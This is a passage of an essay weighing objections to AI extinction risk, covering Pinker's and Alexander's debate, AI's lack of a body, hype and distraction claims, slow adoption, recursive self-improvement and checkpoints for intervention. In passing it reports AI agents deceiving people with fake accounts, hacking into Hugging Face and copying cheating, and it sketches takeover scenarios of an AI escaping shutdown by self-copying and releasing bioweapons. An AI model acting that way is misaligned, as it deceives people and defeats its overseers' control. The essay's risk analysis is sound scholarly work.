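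This objection is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no wants. Boudry says that an AI professing undying love only appears to have romantic feelings. If that is right, an AI expressing concern for humanity only appears concerned. One can't dismiss a model's deception as mimicry while trusting its kindness as real. One could judge the model by its behavior alone, but then its deception counts too.

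Even if a machine had a fairly exact copy of ordinary human values, that wouldn't settle whether it would harm us. Most people would be uneasy about giving any human, however decent, power that nobody could take back.

### Intelligence is not a single quantity

People who fear superintelligence often picture intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, then chimpanzees, then people, and machines climbing past them all. Pinker has objected to this picture for years. In 2022 he debated by email whether larger language models would eventually do all human intellectual work. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential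 risk* (2023) quoted Pinker's complaint that people worried about extinction start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another.

In September 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of calling people like him paranoid and challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs, but he offered four arguments. First, he thinks the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans to smart humans to a superintelligence that knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't learn undiscovered facts about the world without observation and experiment.

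Alexander replied on 6 October that his argument doesn't require anything so grand. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and models will eventually overtake people unless progress levels off first. He reminded Pinker that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another, and that Pinker had guessed later models would keep making such mistakes. GPT-4 got this right. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. OpenAI has since built a model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

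Alexander also appealed to correlations between abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that are best at translating languages are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in these skills.

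The correlation among AI models is weaker evidence than it sounds that intelligence is a single quantity. New cars tend to be both faster and safer than old ones because manufacturers have improved many things at once, not because one quantity explains both. New AI models likewise have more computing power and more data of many kinds. The skills that nobody set out to train are better evidence for Alexander. But he doesn't need to show that intelligence is one quantity, because separate abilities can all improve together. The danger depends on whether machines become better than people at the things that bring power.

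Pinker is right that any mechanism handles some problems better than others, and people could exploit a machine's blind spots in a conflict. But a system that broke into computers better than any human would be dangerous even if it couldn't fold a shirt. A bigger problem for his argument is that the examples he and Marcus picked of problems that are hard for language models soon stopped being hard. If each mechanism suits particular problems, the theory should help predict which ones will stay hard.

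His point about observation is stronger. A superintelligence couldn't work out how a new drug affects the human body by thought alone, or learn how a government will respond to a threat without some experience of governments. Such experiments take time, and other people may notice them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives this point some support.

The usual answer is that a machine could achieve a lot without new experiments. Mathematics needs none, and a program can test an attack on other software thousands of times on a computer. People have also recorded far more observations than any one person could read, and a system that read them all might notice things the experts had missed. The need for experiments therefore matters much more for building weapons or running a country than for proving theorems or hacking. It should slow down a takeover that depends on new physical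 technology, but it doesn't prevent machines from becoming capable enough to overpower people.

Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) gives him a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir", and deducts half a point for taking fifty pages to say it. The slogan is a good reply to anyone who thinks that enough intelligence makes a machine capable of anything, but a poor one to Alexander, who claimed only that models keep getting better at most things and will eventually pass us. Pinker originally complained about "perfect omniscience", but a machine could take control of a great deal without knowing everything.

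Alexander and Pinker disagree less than their tone suggests. Alexander can accept that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, and Pinker can accept that the collection keeps improving. They would still disagree about how much power a general advantage in thinking brings when so much depends on experiments, materials and other people's cooperation, and the examples of the trophies and the rats do little to settle that question.

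Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to sceptics like Pinker, thinks their arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale. Progress might be slower and the machines' abilities more uneven, but the direction would be the same. That is fair, but if the machines' advantage stayed small enough, people might keep control of them indefinitely.

### Software has no body

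A computer program can't pick up a gun or mine copper. Four AI researchers developed this objection in Noema in the months after the 2023 extinction statement. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. They argue that AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It can't physically hunt us, and its effect on the climate is up to us.

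They conclude that a superintelligence would see that it needs people, as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and would try to preserve us. Before it could do without people, companies would have to automate mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and everything that connects them. Each major step would give people a chance to intervene. According to Robbins, Pinker's November reply also treated AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand control to AI.

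The usual reply is that software can act through people by paying, persuading or deceiving them, as Mythos 5 tried to do with its fake accounts. The *Noema* essay considers whether an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. It recommends teaching people about AI manipulation and developing software to detect it, as companies do against phishing emails. This would help a little, but phishing still works despite those defenses.

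A sceptic can answer that an AI able to fool some people may still be unable to run an industrial civilization without them. *AI 2027* concedes this. In its bad ending, the AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases the biological weapons. So both sides agree that a competent AI that wanted to survive would need a robot economy before it could safely get rid of us. An AI that miscalculated, or didn't care about its own survival, might not wait.

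Noema's comparison with plants is less comforting than it looks. People know they need plants but have still cleared a great many forests, because they don't need every tree. Similarly, an AI that needed a hundred thousand technicians would have no selfish reason to look after the other eight billion people. The essay also mentions that plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere, as evidence that superior intelligence isn't what drives extinctions. But about three-quarters of all species died, which suggests that something can help cause a mass extinction without wanting anything or being able to hunt.

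An AI could also rule people while depending on their work, as kings ruled the peasants who fed them. The lack of a body is therefore a better argument against early extinction than against disempowerment, which could happen while people still ran the power plants and mines.

In 2023, the four researchers thought a fully automated economy was unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, which anyone can copy almost instantly. While that remains true, people have time to use the checkpoints the researchers describe. But nobody will label an automated mine or chip factory a step toward human extinction, and its owners will want it because it is cheaper to run.

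## Are the warnings hype, or a distraction from present harms?

Many people distrust whoever is warning about AI, so they never consider the arguments. They suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or they think such talk distracts from harm that AI already does. Others have lived through so many predictions of doom that they ignore new ones.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

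On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed that he and his colleagues did believe it, and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

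Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his equity vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he isn't entirely free of financial interest. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he was afraid that the pressure to race would make it do so.

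Some of Coxon's critics spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but defended him against these attacks. Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, so he was in a good position to report what people at both companies think. That experience doesn't make him an expert on whether a machine could defeat humanity in a war. Following Marcus's distinction, a reader can believe Coxon about what his colleagues fear and still ask whether they are right to fear it.

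### What companies could gain

In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, LaBossiere (2026) lists several ways a company could profit from warning of extinction. The warning works as an advertisement, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone can surely also replace a customer's staff. It might also frighten governments into passing rules that rich companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't, which would be a form of regulatory capture. And if politicians decide that American companies must build the most powerful AI before China does, defence contracts may follow. LaBossiere suspects that the talk of extinction is a rhetorical move, but he also worries that the risk is real, and says he isn't qualified to calculate it.

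In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the technology industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists have let these men set the terms of the debate. He isn't accusing them of lying, because he thinks they have been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) says the warnings haven't hurt business, since a technology that could destroy everyone also looks worth a huge investment.

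Alexander (2026) calls theories of this kind "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that many worried experts have no company to promote. Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Most of the researchers who gave substantial odds of catastrophe in a 2024 survey were academics. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and would have a good reason to use the warnings if they were a sales technique, but he says he isn't worried.

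Alexander also shows that some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he wanted AI organisations to cooperate because he feared they would neglect safety in a race. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent such a race. The adviser later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

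Alexander's remaining argument is that such a plot would be stupid, because a company that tells people its product might kill them gives governments a reason to ban it. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By October, Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). This argument is weaker than the other two, because a company might expect mild rules and large investments, and the warnings have not scared investors away so far.

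### Sincere warnings that serve the speaker

Amodei's record is good evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong for many years. There is also reason to expect industry leaders to believe AI is dangerous whether or not it is, since someone who thinks AI will be enormously powerful has a reason both to fear it and to found a company that builds it.

The record is also no answer to Ball or Marcus, since neither thinks the insiders are pretending. Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, whatever the speakers intended. The problem with Ball's version is that the industry didn't invent the story, though it may have spread it. Good and Bostrom were writing about superintelligent machines long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

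The strongest part of the objection is regulatory capture. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". This could be true even if every signatory sincerely feared extinction, because a licence that only the largest companies can afford protects them from competition. To judge whether a proposed rule would have this effect, one can check what it would cost a small company and whether it would restrict the company proposing it. A badly designed licence is a reason to write a better one, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

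Lazar and colleagues also reasonably ask why the signatories don't shut down their data centres if they believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. The usual answer is that another company would build the same thing. LaBossiere compares this to a neighbour who keeps working on a home project that might blow up the street, on the grounds that somebody else would do it otherwise. It is a poor excuse, but plenty of people sincerely accept poor excuses, so continuing to build is only weak evidence that the companies don't believe their own warnings. Some people do leave. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that two more researchers, Joe Benton and Josh Engels, were moving to independent safety work.

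LaBossiere's comparison makes the danger harder to dismiss. He concludes that the neighbours should stop the project if the man is right about the explosion, and also if he is mistaken but they can't tell. Even if the man is trying to deceive them, his warning might happen to be true.

People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the idea that the warnings are a paid influence campaign because they want AI to remain unregulated. He accepts that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings, too. Disqualifying everyone who has a motive would exclude most people from the debate.

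In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) suggests the more practical rule of filtering out attacks on motive unless they bear on the credibility of the advice, because people with something to lose often attack whoever raises an alarm. Motive does matter when the public has only someone's word to go on, as with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, but it matters much less when outsiders can examine the evidence. Outsiders can examine the replays of Mythos 5's attack, for example, and AISI, which published them, doesn't sell AI models.

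### The distraction argument

AI companies use large amounts of electricity and water, train models on other people's work and sell tools for surveillance. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Hall et al., 2026) argues that stories about catastrophe obscure these conflicts and give industry insiders more authority than democratic debate does. After Coxon's resignation, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) said the press's interest in doomsday distracts from the collapse of American regulators.

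Swoboda and colleagues turn this complaint into an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the remaining question is whether they are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

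Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to a 2024 report. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made more people worry. Marcus claims that investors put in billions more whenever somebody predicts doom, but the products were improving throughout the period, which could also explain the investment.

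AI executives are prominent in the policy debate, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in the debates about their industries too, and they usually played down the danger. Executives' influence probably comes from money and existing power. Many signatories of the extinction statement were academics or others with no company to protect.

The evidence on how companies frame the discussion is more mixed than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. They point out that Google's chief executive publicly called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so the company does not talk only about the distant future. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. However, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, finds that its executives emphasised catastrophic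 risks while deflecting attention from nearer problems such as lost jobs. AI companies have also become much more outspoken about extinction since Swoboda and colleagues wrote, and some now call for slower development. The distraction effect therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2025, at least for some companies.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples are evidence against a general shift in politicians' attention towards future dangers, but both are American, and a shift could have happened elsewhere.

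The second premise depends on attention being fixed, so that any time spent on extinction is taken away from problems such as bias. This is sometimes true. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose. Other measures, such as outside inspection of AI models, could help with both. They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than showing they are false. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers who judge arguments by their authors' motives might dismiss the paper for that reason, but the premises are easy enough to check.

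### Experiments on distraction

If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, reading about it should make them less worried about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

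The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. Only one result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The fall didn't recur in the third and largest experiment, whose figures are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

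The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because reading five headlines once is very different from following months of news coverage, and the people in these experiments didn't have to divide a budget or decide what to put in a bill. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Settling that would require tracking what legislatures, newspapers and grantmakers worked on before and after a surge of interest in extinction, and September 2026 would be a good month to start from.

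Talking about extinction may also be a poor way for a company to distract the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst, and those about jobs and children did best.

Warnings about extinction could be correct even if they did distract from present harms. The distraction argument is about how much attention a danger should get. That depends partly on how likely the danger is, which the argument doesn't address.

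### Predictions of doom that failed

People have often predicted disasters that didn't happen. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident, dated forecasts, and the GPT-2 episode is a reason to doubt AI companies' judgment about particular models. Coxon's claim about the end of the decade can be checked in 2030. But failed predictions are weak evidence that nothing terrible will happen. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record would contain only failed predictions of extinction, however large the danger had been.

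Surviving past dangers is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle on any flight, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so those flights were almost no evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'. The flights at least used the same kind of spacecraft. Past alarms about famine or GPT-2 concerned things very different from a machine more capable than people, so surviving them is even weaker evidence that people would survive such a machine.

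## Will slow adoption, slowing progress or ordinary defences contain the risk?

Some sceptics accept that AI systems could become very capable and pursue bad aims, but expect people to cope. New technology usually spreads slowly, research tends to get harder as a field advances, and people build defences against dangers they discover. These objections are harder to answer than the ones about machines' motives or companies' hype. All three depend on how fast AI is moving, and a good deal of evidence about that emerged in 2026.

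### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they think it is a tool people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They call this the median outcome and don't put probabilities on the alternatives.

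They distinguish invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into useful products, and adoption happens when people and companies decide to use the products. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds a slower stage called adaptation, in which organisations rearrange their work around the technology. For example, factory owners first tried putting electric generators where their steam engines had been, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to develop factories that made good use of electricity. Because electricity could power a machine anywhere in the building, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. They also had to hire and train people differently. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software.

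Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor probably suspected sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

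General-purpose agents have a similar problem. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a bank could then use it for those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks they examined distinguished these cases. When they tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

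Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people worried about superintelligence focus too much on controlling an AI system's intelligence, which matters less than its power to change the world around it. Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who stay in charge of a machine much stronger than they are. A brilliant system that can't spend money or change important records has little power, and its owners can decide whether to give it more.

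Limiting an AI agent's permissions is useful because a company can check them much more easily than the agent's motives. But an agent that is good enough at hacking can gain power its owners did not grant, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

The argument from slow adoption has a similar gap. Careful hospitals and banks may delay AI's effects on medicine and finance for years, but a criminal doesn't need anybody's approval to use AI. AI companies also use their own models before releasing them, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no outside customers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they are too quick to infer from gradual effects that AI resembles earlier technologies. The effects could be gradual at first and then speed up.

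### The singularity hypothesis

Advances in AI could stop being gradual if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The singularity hypothesis holds that once AI systems can do AI research about as well as people, they will improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed us, as I. J. Good imagined in 1965.

Thorstad criticised this idea in his 2024 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, chipmakers kept doubling the density of their chips for decades, but economists estimate that each doubling came to need about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at whichever step is hardest to speed up, such as building chip factories. And exponential growth in computing power has often brought only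 steady gains in performance, as in chess.

Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, though, because the number of AI researchers could grow as fast as the problems get harder. Suppose AI systems do twice as much research each time they become twice as capable, and each doubling of capability takes *r* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *r*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months and *r* is 1.5, the next two take 9 months and just under 7, and progress keeps speeding up. If *r* is 3, they take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Research gets harder in both cases, so Thorstad's argument requires it to get harder fast enough to prevent this acceleration. We can't tell from the history of chips whether that is true of AI software.

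Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Narayanan estimates that even before AI, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need, planning, and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. For progress to become explosive, AI has to take over nearly every step, because any steps that remain limit the overall speed.

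Narayanan also points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own design and a program keeps the ones that work, which he considers a glorified version of an old technique. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects the easier kind to improve qualities a computer can measure, such as speed, much more than creativity. He may be right about creativity in general, but his claim in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to great feats of scientific invention looks much weaker now that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

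### The pace of AI research in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

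The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which weakens Thorstad's argument. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, objects that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most here. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned public share sale at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

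The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, took the report very seriously. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that Anthropic was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

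Such a large change in three months partly shows how unreliable the dates are. Even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November below 4%. The model or the measurement that contradicts it could be wrong, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3-fold. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, most of which pointed to 2027 or 2028. These methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot.

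Other measures had suggested a slower pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible, since AI could be behind the scenario on benchmarks but ahead of it in speeding up the next year's research.

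The task lengths that Williams cites double every few months, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what length would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any length would. The measure also requires only a 50% success rate, so it doesn't capture the problem Narayanan worries about. An agent that finishes a week's work half the time may be very useful to a researcher who can check the result, but not to a hospital that can't.

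METR has measured an acceleration, but progress that settled at twice its old pace wouldn't be an explosion. We would learn much more from a repeat of the study in late 2027. If AI were doing nearly all of Anthropic's research tasks by then and progress were still only twice as fast as before, Thorstad and Narayanan would look right about bottlenecks. If progress were five times as fast without a similar increase in computing power, it would be very hard to keep calling AI a normal technology.

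### Slow effects in the wider economy

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and METR's estimate of the gain in overall progress is only about twofold. Much of the apparent gain disappears between writing code and building a better model, as one would expect if other steps are slowing the work. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argues that AI already writes nearly all the code for many software teams. Those teams still need people, and it isn't clear how much better off their customers are.

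The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks, according to a summary of his talk in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Jobs have also lasted longer than some experts expected. Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Narayanan points out that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI was almost as good as people at translation nearly a decade ago.

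All this supports Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption. It is much weaker evidence against self-improvement, because a few thousand researchers working twice as fast would barely affect the output of a country with about 160 million workers. AI could become superhuman at research while most offices were still learning what to use it for. Several years of economic growth well above Cowen's 2.5% would count against the normal-technology view, but ordinary growth next year wouldn't show that AI companies were far from building something dangerous.

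Slow adoption reduces some risks. In scenarios of gradual disempowerment, people lose their economic influence, and this is less likely to happen suddenly if companies take decades to reorganise. Slow adoption would also leave an AI without the automated mines and factories it needs to survive without us. It offers less protection from a system that escapes control inside an AI company, or from a person who uses AI as a weapon.

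### LeCun's countermeasures

LeCun thinks people will make AI safe as they develop it, much as they have with other machines. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. It compares LeCun's argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled.

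LeCun argues that new attacks have usually led to new defences, and he expects the same with AI. If someone uses an AI system to manipulate you, he predicts, it will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead for long.

Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. He argues that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complicated program in history without a bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men agree about what AI can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

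Yampolskiy asks for too much. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever, but engineers can make a collapse very unlikely, and many software bugs do little damage. The rogue agents of 2026 were serious failures that people survived and studied, and LeCun expects progress to happen this way. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a 2024 post by an AI researcher, argues that systems need only be as well aligned as they are powerful. A chatbot that can't take any actions isn't an existential risk, even if its aims are bad. If systems gain power slowly enough, safety work can keep up.

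But LeCun's comparison with spam filters also fails for the most serious threats. We tolerate spam filters that miss some messages because one bad email rarely does much harm. A defence against engineered pandemics must let very few through. Response times also vary enormously. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours, while a vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people.

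AI defenders might fail along with the systems they are supposed to stop. In Vaid's experiments, agents often copied cheating they saw a teammate get away with, and most of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. A personal assistant built from the same model as the attacker could share its weaknesses. Using unrelated models would help but cost more.

There is now also some evidence against LeCun's claim that breakthroughs spread quickly. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. That lead may still be short. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the lead less decisive but wouldn't make anyone safer.

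The argument would look stronger if defenders repeatedly found and countered new kinds of attack before the attacks did serious harm, even as the attacking systems improved. Longer delays between an attack and a working defence would support Yampolskiy's view, particularly if the defensive systems themselves started to go wrong.

### Checkpoints for intervention

Even if defences failed, people might still have several chances to stop. When asked in 2016 about AI causing human extinction, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one."

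Swoboda and colleagues turn this into what they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after a series of steps, such as building it, letting it control the resources it runs on, automating the economy and giving it access to weapons. People could also shut it down if it became dangerous. They can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

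They are not convinced by the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. Such a system might make money on financial markets, hack its way into weapons facilities instead of waiting for permission, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is plausible but depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If Pinker is right about the need for experiments, even a brilliant planner would need time, which its opponents could use. The later checkpoints are therefore worth keeping, though relying on them would be rash.

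Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop. The argument shows at most that people could prevent a catastrophe, not that they would, and the record so far is mixed. No leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing alignment tests, which shows that a company can stop at a checkpoint when it has clear evidence of a problem with one product.

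The evidence is often less clear. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that figure. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the document's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

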